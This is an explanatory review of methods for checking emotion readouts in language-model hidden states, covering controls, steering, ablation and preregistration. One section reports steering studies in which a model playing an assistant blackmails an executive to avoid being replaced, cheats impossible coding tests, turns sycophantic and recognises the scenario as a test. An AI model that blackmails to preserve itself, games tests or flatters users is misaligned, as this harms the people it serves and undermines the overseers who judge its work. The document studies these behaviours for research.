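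Hollowell then ran the directions over 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens) from four public collections and compared each direction's readings there with its readings on its own stories. The stories scored higher for all 171 emotions. The median gap was 2.08 standard deviations of the public-document readings, and the smallest was 1.01. If those readings followed a bell curve, about 2% would exceed the average story's reading for a direction with the median gap, and about 16% for the direction with the smallest.

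Part of that gap comes from the way the directions are built. With μ_e as the average hidden state for emotion e, μ as the overall average of the stories, d_e as the cleaned direction and n as the average for everyday text, the gap before scaling is

d_e · (μ_e − n) = d_e · (μ_e − μ) + d_e · (μ − n)

The first term on the right equals the squared length of d_e, so it is always positive. The second depends on how emotional fiction in general differs from everyday text, and can have either sign. Hollowell accepts that high readings on the fitting stories are expected, and treats the gap as a check on scale, not as independent proof of meaning. Scoring new stories written by someone else would be a stronger test.

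The gaps were smallest for forms of diffuse distress, including "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt", all below 1.2 standard deviations. The gaps for "playful", "lazy", "amused" and "sleepy" all exceeded 3.8. The small gaps for distress are a problem for anyone who mainly wants to monitor it. Hollowell suggests that everyday text contains a lot of generic distress language, which would make distress harder to pick out.

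The highest-scoring tokens were less reassuring, because for 90 of the 171 directions the highest reading fell on a numeral, punctuation mark, function word or white space. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. The readings peaked on contractions such as "didn't" and on citations, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both emotions.

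Random directions help to explain this. Hollowell tested 200 of them, and 66.0% peaked on tokens of this kind, compared with 51.5% of the emotion directions in the same test. Extreme readings therefore tend to land on such tokens whatever the direction, though less often for emotion directions than for random ones.

Some of the misplaced peaks were close to emotional language. Thirty-six directions peaked on the numeral in an anonymised name, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", so anyone looking only at the top token would see a "1". Tigges and colleagues had earlier found that models partly summarise sentiment at names and punctuation, so the model may store the information at the numeral. The peaks may also be a quirk of the anonymised data, and we can't tell which from Hollowell's measurements.

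Related directions also peaked in the same places. Eight of the ten joy directions shared one top token, a numeral in a single chatbot conversation. Hollowell collected the 20 highest-scoring windows for each of 16 fear directions, 320 in total, and found only 72 distinct peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. Hollowell writes that, at the extremes, the fear family works as a single detector of racing hearts. A spike in "scared" therefore doesn't distinguish being scared from being frightened or unnerved.

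Hollowell argues that the evidence from whole passages still holds, because the directions generally find emotional stretches of text even when they misplace the peak. To support this, Hollowell measures how strongly the readings for each pair of emotions rise and fall together in the 723 highest-scoring documents. Those correlations closely match the cosines between the directions (r = 0.907). Subtracting each document's average lowers r only to 0.895, so shared topics explain little of the match.

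This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions with the same angles between them might match almost as well. Two directions with a high cosine tend to give similar readings on any text, and if hidden states varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the two readings would equal the cosine exactly. The passages themselves are better support, since Hollowell judged them emotionally apt apart from the misplaced peaks.

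Hollowell also tried Anthropic's test with 12 short scenarios, and it failed. At the last token of the user's message, the correct direction never had the highest raw score. After Hollowell subtracted each direction's average across the scenarios, the correct one ranked in the top 15 of 171 every time. But Hollowell chose this adjustment after seeing the failure, so the study reports the result only as a clue. The base model also had no assistant turn to read, and the user's last token was the weaker position even in Claude.

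### Whether the scores add anything to the model's own answer

A readout can track emotion accurately yet be no more useful than asking the model. Khan and colleagues tested whether a sentiment readout improves on asking, using two small Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They fitted difference-of-means directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from 7,417 single-label GoEmotions comments, comparing each emotion with the other seven.

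They chose the layer by how well the cleaned directions recognised emotions in held-out GoEmotions comments and in a second dataset, EmpatheticDialogues. For each layer, they averaged the AUROCs over that layer and its two neighbours, then computed

0.7 × the lower of the two datasets' means + 0.3 × the lower of their 25th percentiles

Using the lower value favours layers that work on both datasets, and using the 25th percentile penalises layers that fail on some emotions. This rule selected layer 14 for the smaller model and layer 18 for the larger, where the directions had average AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.896 on GoEmotions. EmpatheticDialogues was originally meant to test transfer, but it is not an independent test because it was also used to choose the layer.

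In neutral comments, one component accounted for over 99% of the variation in hidden states at the chosen layers. Removing the neutral components raised the single directions' mean AUROC across all layers from about 0.61 to 0.88 or 0.89. A sentiment classifier trained on all eight scores did about as well without this cleaning, probably because it can cancel out variation that the scores share.

In the two models, that classifier correctly identified the sentiment of 89% and 91% of tweets, and of 82% and 79% of film-review sentences. A classifier that used the full hidden state did better, at 89% to 93%. The emotion scores therefore keep much, but not all, of the sentiment information.

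Khan and colleagues also removed the emotion directions while the models classified tweets. Accuracy fell by over 9 percentage points, compared with less than 1 when they removed random directions. Most of that difference arose because the emotion directions accounted for far more of each hidden state, so removing them made a larger change. When the researchers scaled the removal down to match the size of the random one, accuracy still fell by 2.4 points more than with random directions in the smaller model and 1.1 more in the larger. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion directions also contained 41 to 67% of a fitted sentiment direction, so even the extra loss may not be specific to emotion.

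The comparison with the model's own answer uses the *margin*, which is the log probability the model gives to "positive" minus the log probability it gives to "negative". Khan and colleagues trained one classifier on the margin alone, one on the margin plus random features, and one on the margin plus the eight emotion scores. They then tested all three, unchanged, on 20,000 Amazon reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent.

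| Test (training data) | Model | Margin only | With random features | With emotion scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets (tweets) | 0.5B | 85.88 | 86.93 | 92.14 |
| Tweets (tweets) | 3B | 92.48 | 92.50 | 94.03 |
| Film reviews (film reviews) | 0.5B | 89.14 | 89.75 | 90.18 |
| Film reviews (film reviews) | 3B | 91.34 | 91.24 | 91.44 |
| Amazon (film reviews) | 0.5B | 92.05 | 92.57 | 93.63 |
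| Amazon (film reviews) | 3B | 95.86 | 95.85 | 95.90 |
| Amazon (tweets) | 0.5B | 92.13 | 92.24 | 92.65 |
| Amazon (tweets) | 3B | 95.78 | 95.68 | 95.48 |

The emotion scores helped a lot on tweets in the smaller model, but most of that gain disappeared on Amazon reviews. In the larger model, they made almost no difference on Amazon reviews after training on film reviews and lowered accuracy after training on tweets. They improved accuracy over the unadjusted model in all four Amazon settings, which would look like a success without the margin-only column.

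These comparisons don't include a word counter, which might have matched the gain on tweets. The task is also easy to pose to the model as a two-answer question. Emotion scores could be more useful where the model's answer is less direct, such as distinguishing fear from anger in a message it hasn't been asked to classify. A mood study can check this by asking the model to rate the same passages and testing whether the readout improves on those ratings.

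### Two methods and two traits

Two scores with different labels may measure largely the same thing. In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. If they don't, the scores reflect the method more than the trait.

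In this invented example, a researcher scores the same passages for valence and arousal, once with fitted directions and once with word lists from a J-lens. The table gives the correlations.

| | Arousal, directions | Valence, J-lens | Arousal, J-lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valence, directions | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Arousal, directions | | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Valence, J-lens | | | 0.50 |

The two methods' valence scores correlate at 0.70. This is higher than the correlation between valence and arousal within either method (0.60 for the directions and 0.50 for the J-lens), so valence passes. Their arousal scores correlate at only 0.45, which might look respectable if reported alone but is lower than both within-method correlations, so arousal fails. Squaring the correlations shows that the directions' valence score accounts for 36% of the variation in their arousal score, while the J-lens's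 arousal score accounts for only 20% of it.

The correlation of 0.60 between valence and arousal could come from the test passages, if most of the pleasant ones are also exciting. Using equal numbers of excited, contented, terrified and gloomy passages would remove that link, and any remaining correlation would suggest that the readout is the cause. The test also needs many passages. With 50, a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.60 could easily be due to chance. The standard error falls to about 0.03 with 800 passages.

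The two methods should have as little in common as possible. Two directions fitted to the same stories will agree partly because they share the stories' faults. With real readouts, arousal is probably more likely to fail than valence. Hollowell's arousal axis depended on the number of emotions, and the nine-story recipe behind the valence axis in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* did not work for arousal in text. The same test suits pairs such as "afraid" and "angry", where the shared unpleasantness could easily dominate.

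### Emotion that the readout misses

These controls all guard against high scores when the emotion is absent, but a low score can also be wrong, sometimes for trivial reasons. Early search patterns for emotion words in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* matched "bor" only as a complete word, so they missed "bored" and "boredom". Errors like this led to undercounts for 7 of 12 emotions.

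A readout can also fail when the hidden state contains the emotion along directions that the readout ignores. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested five models that take recorded speech as input, using two collections of recordings. They asked each model whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and collection, the models answered correctly 47% of the time. A linear classifier on the hidden state at the same token was right 75% of the time, on speakers it hadn't been trained on.

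To find where the information went missing, they compared four accuracies for the same answer. The results for one model, Phi-4-MM, on the recordings called CREMA-D were:

| What determines the answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The model's written answer | 0.279 |
| The highest of the four options' logits | 0.279 |
| A classifier trained on differences between those logits | 0.354 |
| A classifier trained on the whole hidden state | 0.722 |

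The third row improves on the second because the model gives some options higher logits regardless of the recording, and a trained classifier can correct for that. The much larger improvement in the last row comes from information that the four logits don't contain. Four logits have only three independent differences, and these differences depend on at most three directions in the hidden state. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to those directions has no effect on which option gets the highest logit.

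The same arithmetic limits a mood score built from a lexicon. If the score depends only on the lens's dot products for 20 fear words, it reflects at most 20 directions out of several thousand. Fear that the model represents outside those directions will not change the score, however strong that fear is.

Peng and Nuchged checked whether the extra information was about emotion. Loudness alone can separate some acted emotions, so they took three directions outside the answer readout and removed the part that 20 acoustic measurements could predict. Accuracy using what remained was between 0.35 and 0.75, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Some unmeasured property of the sound could still be responsible.

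But the part of this information that Peng and Nuchged tested by intervention had little effect on the answers. They chose the four directions outside the readout that a trained emotion classifier relied on most. They then replaced the hidden state's values along these directions with those from the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion. The answer changed at most about 2 percentage points more often than when they replaced four random directions. Replacing the readout's own four directions raised the rate by up to 36 points. They caution that emotion information spread over more directions could still affect the answer. The five models are also closely related, since four build on Qwen language models. No one has run the same comparison for a mood score on text. A low score may therefore mean that the hidden state holds no emotion information, or that it holds some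 that the readout can't reach and the model may not be using.

A researcher can check whether the readout misses emotion by training a classifier on the full hidden state, testing it on new writers and topics, and comparing it with the readout on the same passages. If the classifier detects fear where the readout doesn't, and passes the controls for words and topic, the readout is missing information about fear that the hidden state contains.

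The miss rate also determines what a low score is worth. Suppose 10% of passages are fearful, and a readout flags 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Among passages it doesn't flag, the share that are fearful is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 7.6%

A flag from this readout raises the chance of fear from 10% to 40%, but a low score lowers it only to 7.6%.

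## Testing whether changing the representation changes the model

A readout can pass all these controls and still track information that the model never uses. Researchers check for this by changing the representation while the model runs and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Why a model may not use what a readout finds

Later layers use only some of the information in a hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and only the first affects whether the reply is warm or formal. If sad passages raise both numbers, a classifier trained on the second will detect sadness well, but changing that number won't change the reply's tone.

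A classifier may also detect something that accompanies the emotion. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, used sparse autoencoders to follow emotion recognition through the layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Features for syntax appeared first, then those for topics and situations, and finally those for emotions. They conclude that classifiers that find emotion in middle layers are probably detecting related concepts.

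Researchers switched off individual features and measured how much the logit for each emotion word changed. In Gemma 2 2B, only two features specific to disgust changed any emotion's logit by more than 0.4, while anger and joy had more such features. A disgust readout might therefore identify disgust in text accurately but rely on features that have little influence on the model's answer.

### Steering and ablation

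*Steering* adds a direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + α r d

Here d is the direction scaled to length 1, r is the average length of hidden states at that layer, and α is the strength. *Ablation* removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

If a hidden state is (2, 1) and the "afraid" direction is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the state and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with the direction is 0. If hidden states have an average length of 4, steering at strength 0.5 adds 0.5 × 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original state, giving (3.2, 2.6) and a dot product of 4.

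Sofroniew and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the average hidden-state length, as in this formula, which makes strengths comparable across layers. If a hidden state of average length is perpendicular to the direction, a strength of 0.05 raises its cosine with the direction to 0.05, and a strength of 0.5 raises it to 0.45. A cosine of 0.45 is far outside the −0.10 to 0.10 range in which the team plots ordinary readings. Steering at several layers can change the state more, because the residual stream carries each addition forward.

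Ablation can also push a state outside its usual range. If neutral text has an average projection of 5 on "afraid" and frightening text has 7, setting the projection to zero puts it far below the neutral average. Setting it to 5 instead would remove the difference between the texts without creating an unusual state.

To show that the particular direction matters, researchers compare it with random directions that change the hidden state by the same amount. For steering, the changes are equal if the directions have the same length. For ablation, the formula rescales every direction to length 1, so the size of the change depends only on how much of the hidden state lies along the direction. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, its projection onto a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, while its projection onto an emotion direction may be much larger, as in Khan and colleagues'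 tweet experiment.

Steering can also damage the model's general abilities. Researchers can check this by measuring how well the steered model predicts unrelated text and whether its answers are still coherent. This check matters most when an experiment compares only two logits, because even a badly damaged model will give one of them a higher value. Shu and colleagues report that their feature steering improved emotion recognition while largely preserving language modelling. Researchers can also reverse the sign of the steering, since general damage should have similar effects in both directions.

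The result of an intervention can also depend on which behaviour is measured. *J-Space* describes an intervention on how Claude represented the language of a Spanish passage. Claude's answer to an explicit question changed to "Victor Hugo", but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. A researcher who measured only the continuation would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the representation.

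### Steering Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in eight categories: helpful, engaging, social, self-curiosity, neutral, aversive, misaligned and unsafe. They asked the model to choose between the activities in every ordered pair, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They started its answer with an opening bracket and took the model's choice to be whichever of "A" and "B" had the higher logit. Because each pair appears in both orders, a habit of choosing "A" doesn't favour any activity.

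They then converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

In a separate prompt, the team asked how Claude would feel about each activity and took the emotion readings in the middle layers, on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. These correlations don't show that the emotion directions affect which activities Claude chooses. For example, words about fraud could raise the "hostile" reading even if Claude avoids fraud only because of its safety training.

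To test for an effect, the team split the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion direction at strength 0.5 to the tokens of one group, left the other group unchanged, and repeated all the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, each one's original correlation with preference predicted its steering effect at r = 0.85.

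These are large effects. In a standard Elo system, the total number of points is fixed, so if half the activities gain 212 points on average, the other half lose 212. On the usual chess scale, that 424-point gap would mean a steered activity beats a previously equal, unsteered one about 92% of the time.

The gain from "blissful" is more convincing than the loss from "hostile", because garbling an activity's description would probably make the activity less attractive. But at strength 0.5, the experiment shows how the model responds to a much stronger signal than it normally gets. According to Hong, natural "blissful" readings on these activities ranged only from about −0.02 to 0.04.

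The correlation of 0.85 doesn't confirm 35 separate labels. Many of the directions share a valence component, so a single effect of valence on preference could produce most of the pattern. The team also chose the 35 emotions to cover both positive and negative correlations, which tends to give a higher r than a narrower set would.

It is also unclear whether steering changes the model's attitude to an activity or its understanding of the activity. Adding the "hostile" direction at the words "format data" may make the task seem to involve hostile people. The direction affects the model's choice in both cases, but it measures how the model reacts only if steering changes the attitude. The team examined the effect on the model's understanding separately.

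### Steering blackmail, cheating and sycophancy

The team also tested more complex behaviour with weaker steering, at strengths between −0.1 and 0.1. In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails. Alex learns that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

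The cheating test used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. One requires a function that adds up 100,000 numbers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The model can cheat by noticing that the numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced and using a formula for their sum. In one steered run, it wrote a function that checked the spacing of only ten numbers before applying the formula to the whole list.

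The table gives the share of runs in which the model blackmailed or cheated. "Less" means subtracting the direction, and "more" means adding it.

| Test | Direction | Strength | Less | Unsteered | More |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0.05 | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 0.05 | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Adding up numbers | Desperate | 0.05 | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Adding up numbers | Calm | 0.05 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
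| All seven programming tasks | Desperate | 0.1 | about 5% | – | about 70% |
| All seven programming tasks | Calm | 0.1 | about 65% | – | about 10% |

General damage to the model is a poor explanation for these results, because reversing the sign reverses the effect. A strength of 0.05 is also much closer to the size of ordinary readings than the 0.5 used in the preference experiment. The pattern was fairly consistent across the seven programming tasks.

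Valence alone doesn't explain the blackmail results either, since adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common. Subtracting "nervous" made it more common, and in those runs the model's reasoning was confident and showed few moral reservations. Adding "desperate" also made blackmail more common, so combining these two unpleasant emotions into a single distress score would hide their opposite effects.

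Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat, so its response didn't count as blackmail. Subtracting "calm" at 0.1 often had the same result. The drop in the blackmail rate therefore doesn't show that stronger steering made the model safer.

The team also compared natural readings across six versions of the blackmail prompt, with 50 runs of each. Versions with higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings before the reply tended to lead to more blackmail. Six prompts are too few to establish much, and differences in their content could affect both the readings and the behaviour. Still, this comparison tests the scores that a mood readout would report.

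In the sycophancy test, users made unlikely claims, and the team measured both excessive agreement and needless harshness. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while subtracting them reduced it but increased harshness. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" increased harshness and had mixed effects on sycophancy. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed. With "loving" added at 0.1, it called their art a profound gift. With "calm" subtracted at 0.1, it told them they were having a mental breakdown. Although adding "calm" reduces blackmail and cheating, it also makes the model more sycophantic, so a high "calm" score is not always a sign of good behaviour.

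These experiments show that adding a direction can change behaviour, but not that desperation caused the blackmail in the 22% of unsteered runs. Subtracting the direction at 0.05 eliminated blackmail, but it may have pushed the reading well below its neutral level. Setting the reading to its neutral average would be a better test of whether the model's own desperation caused the blackmail.

### The reversed sign in Llama

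Hong repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that steering usually moved preferences in the opposite direction from the one the correlations predicted. The readings correlated with preference much as they did in Claude, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering with "content" lowered the activities' scores by 4.6 points on average, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's correlation with preference and its steering effect was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Only 3 of the 35 emotions moved preferences in the expected direction.

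Hong suggests that Llama's safety training causes the reversal. On this account, positive steering makes helpful activities slightly more attractive and harmful or unpleasant ones much less attractive, so the average falls. Of the 32 steered activities, 12 came from the aversive, misaligned and unsafe categories. An earlier run with the same model and code used only four categories of activity, and the effects of all ten steered emotions had the expected sign. Steering toward "grateful" raised scores by 0.5 in that run and lowered them by 4.5 in the later one.

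This explanation fits the change between the two runs, but not all of the later results. Hong also reports that "content" lowered the scores of most of the 32 steered activities. Only 12 of those were harmful, so some activities from the other categories must have lost points too. Reporting the average change for each category would show how much of the reversal the harmful activities explain.

The effects in Llama are also tiny. Hong attributes this to Llama's weaker preferences, which give it a range of Elo scores 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But Claude's "blissful" effect was about 46 times as large as Llama's "content" effect, so it is still about 13 times as large after adjusting for the range.

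The choice of layer may explain some of that difference. Hong steered at layer 21 of 32, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several middle layers. If Llama has already used the activity's words to form its preference by layer 21, changing their representations there will have little effect. Strength may also matter, because the response to a change as large as 0.5 may differ in sign from the response to a small one. Repeating the experiment at several layers and strengths would test both explanations. A sign error in the code seems less likely, since the same code gave the expected sign in the earlier run.

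The high correlation is weaker evidence of a strong causal structure than it looks, although *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong's online account of the work, treats it as confirmation. Hong chose the 35 emotions with the strongest correlations, so they probably fall into one strongly positive group and one strongly negative group. If steering with one group gives slightly different results from steering with the other, the correlation can be close to 1 or −1 even when the effects are only a few points.

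The sign matters because, if "content" represents something positive about an activity, adding it should make the activity more attractive. A result of −0.962 contradicts that prediction as strongly as 0.962 would support it. A test that counted only the size would accept the label in both cases.

Flipping the sign of the score wouldn't solve the problem, because in Llama the sign changed between runs even though the emotion directions barely changed. The Llama result supports using the directions to predict preferences, but not the claim that raising a positive emotion makes activities more attractive.

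### Removing a valence axis

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, used ablation to test a valence axis. Radwan wrote roughly 50 short paragraphs for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then averaged the final-token hidden states within each category. The valence axis is the direction along which these nine averages differ most. Radwan removed this axis at every layer and token while three models read sentences from film reviews.

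| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) | Average change with random directions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% | −5.5 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | −15.8 | −0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | −37.2 | −0.08 |

The drops are large, but they are in the accuracy of a separate classifier, not of the models' own answers. Radwan trained this classifier on 2,000 unaltered hidden states and applied it to the altered ones. The results therefore show that the classifier relies on the valence axis, but not that the models do. Hollinsworth and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, measured how well the model itself classified reviews.

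The classifier could fail while the hidden states still contain all the information it needs. Suppose it calls a sentence positive when its score is above zero, and positive sentences score 3 while negative ones score −3. If removing the axis lowers every score by 4, the scores become −1 and −7. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the classifier now calls every sentence negative, so its accuracy on a balanced set falls to 50%. Qwen3 8B's accuracy of 50.46% would fit this explanation. Training a new classifier on the altered states would show whether the sentiment information was gone.

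The random control has two weaknesses. Radwan matched the random directions to the valence axis in length, which doesn't affect ablation, and ablating the valence axis may have removed much more of each hidden state than ablating a random direction did. Radwan also used only three random directions per model. Radwan reports that the drop in Qwen3 8B was 196 standard deviations from the random results, but three values give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. Even if the valence axis were just another random direction, it would have the largest effect of the four a quarter of the time.

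Steering tested the models' own output. Adding the axis shifted the sentiment of text from Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations between steering strength and sentiment of up to 0.45. In Qwen and Gemma models, the correlations were below 0.05 in size and not significant. Steering therefore didn't work in the Qwen family, even though Qwen3 8B had the largest drop in the ablation test. We would expect this if the ablation mainly disrupted the separate classifier, although the model might also use the axis to read sentiment but not to write it.

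### Changing the judgements behind an emotion

Steering can also test whether a model distinguishes emotions the way a psychological theory predicts. According to *appraisal theory*, emotions come from judgements about a situation, such as whether it is pleasant and who caused it. Guilt and anger are both unpleasant, but people tend to feel guilt about something they did and anger about something another person did.

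Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether changing the representation changes the model. They used short descriptions of events, written by people who had also reported their emotions and rated their appraisals of the events. They prompted models to name the emotion in each description and kept only the descriptions for which the model's answer matched the emotion the person had reported. For each appraisal, they fitted a direction that predicted people's ratings from the hidden state.

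Appraisal directions overlap, so the team first removed from each one the part it shared with the others, as the Qwen demonstration did with emotions. They then steered the model with what remained.

At layer 9 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, adding the direction for "someone else caused this" made the model answer "anger" more often, while subtracting it made "guilt" more common. Adding the direction for pleasantness made "joy" and "pride" more common answers, and subtracting it did the same for "sadness", "guilt" and "anger".

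The shift between anger and guilt is the most informative result. Both emotions are unpleasant, so general negativity can't explain the shift, and the model's answers changed in the direction the theory predicts. This is a more specific test than showing that positive emotions make activities more attractive.

In earlier layers, however, the same interventions didn't produce the changes the theory predicts, and in later layers they had no effect. Tak and colleagues suggest that the middle layers overwrite earlier changes, and that by the final layers the model represents appraisals and emotions along separate directions.

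The middle layers also stood out when the team copied the output of the attention units from one description to another, which transferred the emotion most successfully around layers 9 to 11. Layer 9's earlier result is therefore unlikely to come only from picking the best of 16 attempts. But the team ran the appraisal interventions on only one small model, so the result may not hold for others.

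One of the tests with two appraisals is also hard to interpret. Adding pleasantness and "someone else caused this" together produced more "pride" and no "joy" according to the paper's text, but more "joy" according to a figure caption. Appraisal theory associates pride with one's own actions, so the caption fits the theory better.

The team notes that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions, or that emotions may influence appraisals, so they don't claim that the model forms an appraisal and then derives an emotion from it. The experiment suggests judging a mood readout by whether changing a direction affects the emotion it is named for more than other emotions with the same valence.

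### A test that changes only the lens

The valence study on Gemma 3 4B, which counted positive and distress words from a J-lens, also reports a causal test of its metric. The researchers fitted a valence direction in the lens's output from the difference between positive and distressed prompts. They then added this direction to the lens's word scores at strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 and recalculated the metric. The metric changed with the strength, and it changed more than when they added 200 random directions instead.

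As the study describes it, this test changes the lens's output, not the model's hidden states. If the code does the same, the result shows only that the metric changes when its input changes. Suppose the lens gives "hopeless" a score of 6 and "calm" a score of 5, and the valence depends only on the top word. Adding 2 to the score for "calm" puts it first and changes the valence from −1 to 1, but the model's reply stays the same.

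Comparing the valence direction with random directions doesn't show whether the model uses valence, because the valence direction comes from prompts that already differed in their positive and distress words. Adding it will tend to increase the number of positive words and reduce the number of distress words. A random direction will usually change these counts less because it spreads its effect over the whole vocabulary.

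A better test would change the hidden state and let the remaining layers run. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an interactive demonstration, includes an operation that swaps two words' coordinates in the hidden state. For example, suppose the J-lens vectors for "hopeless" and "calm" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The hidden state (2.6, 0.8, 5) is then 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5), so its coordinates are 2 for "hopeless" and 1 for "calm", and the last term belongs to neither word. Swapping the coordinates gives 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5), or (2.2, 1.6, 5).

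Researchers could make this swap while the model reads a threatening sentence, then measure how it performs the task or describes its state. If its behaviour became more like its behaviour after a reassuring sentence, and swaps between unrelated words had little effect, that would be evidence that the model uses what the metric measures.

### When one direction carries several concepts

Even a well-controlled steering experiment can't show which part of a direction produced the effect. Claude's "desperate" direction also promotes the words "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the reading along it rose during a long coding session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The direction may combine desperation with urgency or a shortage of resources, in which case steering would add them together.

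A researcher could fit an "urgent" direction to unemotional texts about deadlines and compare its effects with those of "desperate". These invented blackmail rates show what two explanations would predict, with an unsteered rate of 22%:

| Direction added | Desperation causes blackmail | Urgency causes blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desperate | 72% | 72% |
| Urgent | 25% | 70% |
| Desperate, with the urgent part removed | 65% | 25% |

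The original steering experiment gives the same result under both explanations, so only the other two rows distinguish them. The same comparison could test for any other concept, such as a shortage of resources, but it can't rule out one that nobody has thought to test.

How we interpret the last row also depends on what "desperate" means. Desperate people usually feel that they have to act soon, so removing urgency may remove part of desperation itself. If blackmail then falls to 25%, one researcher could conclude that the direction was mislabelled, and another that desperation affects behaviour through urgency. They would have to agree on a definition before more steering could settle the disagreement.

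## Using the readout in an experiment

Researchers will find it easier to agree on what "desperate" means, and on every other choice in the analysis, before they have seen any results. A researcher testing whether threats raise the "afraid" score in an Assistant's replies might have five ranges of layers, three token windows, two word lists and two ways of scaling to choose from, which makes 60 possible analyses. If threats have no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, 60 independent analyses would produce at least one false positive 95% of the time. These analyses share the same hidden states, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

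### What to fix before looking at the results

The remedy is to write the analysis down first. These entries would do for the invented study of threats:

| Decision | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model checkpoint | Exact revision, numerical precision and chat template |
| Lens or direction file | File checksum, fitting texts and target layer |
| Layers | 20 to 26, each scaled before averaging |
| Token positions | The first 200 tokens of the Assistant's reply |
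| Word list | 40 fear words in a dated file, with their variants |
| Scaling | Mean and spread of 200-token averages in 1,000 neutral replies |
| Threshold | 2.5, chosen on separate development prompts |
| Exclusions | Replies under 200 tokens, counted for each condition |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

How the readings are scaled determines which comparisons are possible. When Sofroniew and colleagues coloured transcripts by emotion, they set the top of the colour scale to the 99th percentile of the readings in that transcript. This makes changes within a transcript easy to see, but even a calm transcript will have some strongly coloured tokens. To compare blackmail prompts with one another, they scaled the readings using the mean and standard deviation across more than 6,000 evaluation transcripts.

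Excluding replies can itself create an effect. If a threatened model gives short refusals on 30% of tasks and an unthreatened one on 5%, dropping short replies removes many more of the threatened cases, perhaps the most fearful ones. Counting the exclusions in each condition shows whether they are uneven, and repeating the analysis with the short replies included shows how much the exclusions change the result.

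The development prompts should also use different tasks from the test prompts. Otherwise, a threshold that suits only a few tasks will seem to work in general.

### When to refit and when to revalidate

*Refitting* a readout means estimating its directions or lens again. *Revalidating* it means keeping them and checking their scores on labelled passages from the new setting. A retrained model usually requires refitting, because training can change which direction represents a concept. If only the text changes, the old readout may still work, so the first step is to revalidate it.

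| Change | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| New checkpoint, even under the same name | Refit, then revalidate |
| Chat model instead of base model | Refit, and keep the old readout for comparison |
| New language | Revalidate on passages that native speakers have labelled |
| New domain, such as coding instead of chat | Revalidate, with neutral text from that domain |
| Quantised weights | Revalidate by running the same passages through both versions |

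Comparing a base model with its chat version is difficult because a difference in scores may come from the directions if each model has its own, while a shared set may suit one model badly. Hollowell's shared directions, for example, gave similar average readings in the two versions of Gemma 2 27B but not in the two 9B versions. It is safest to score both models with both sets of directions and rely only on conclusions that hold with both sets.

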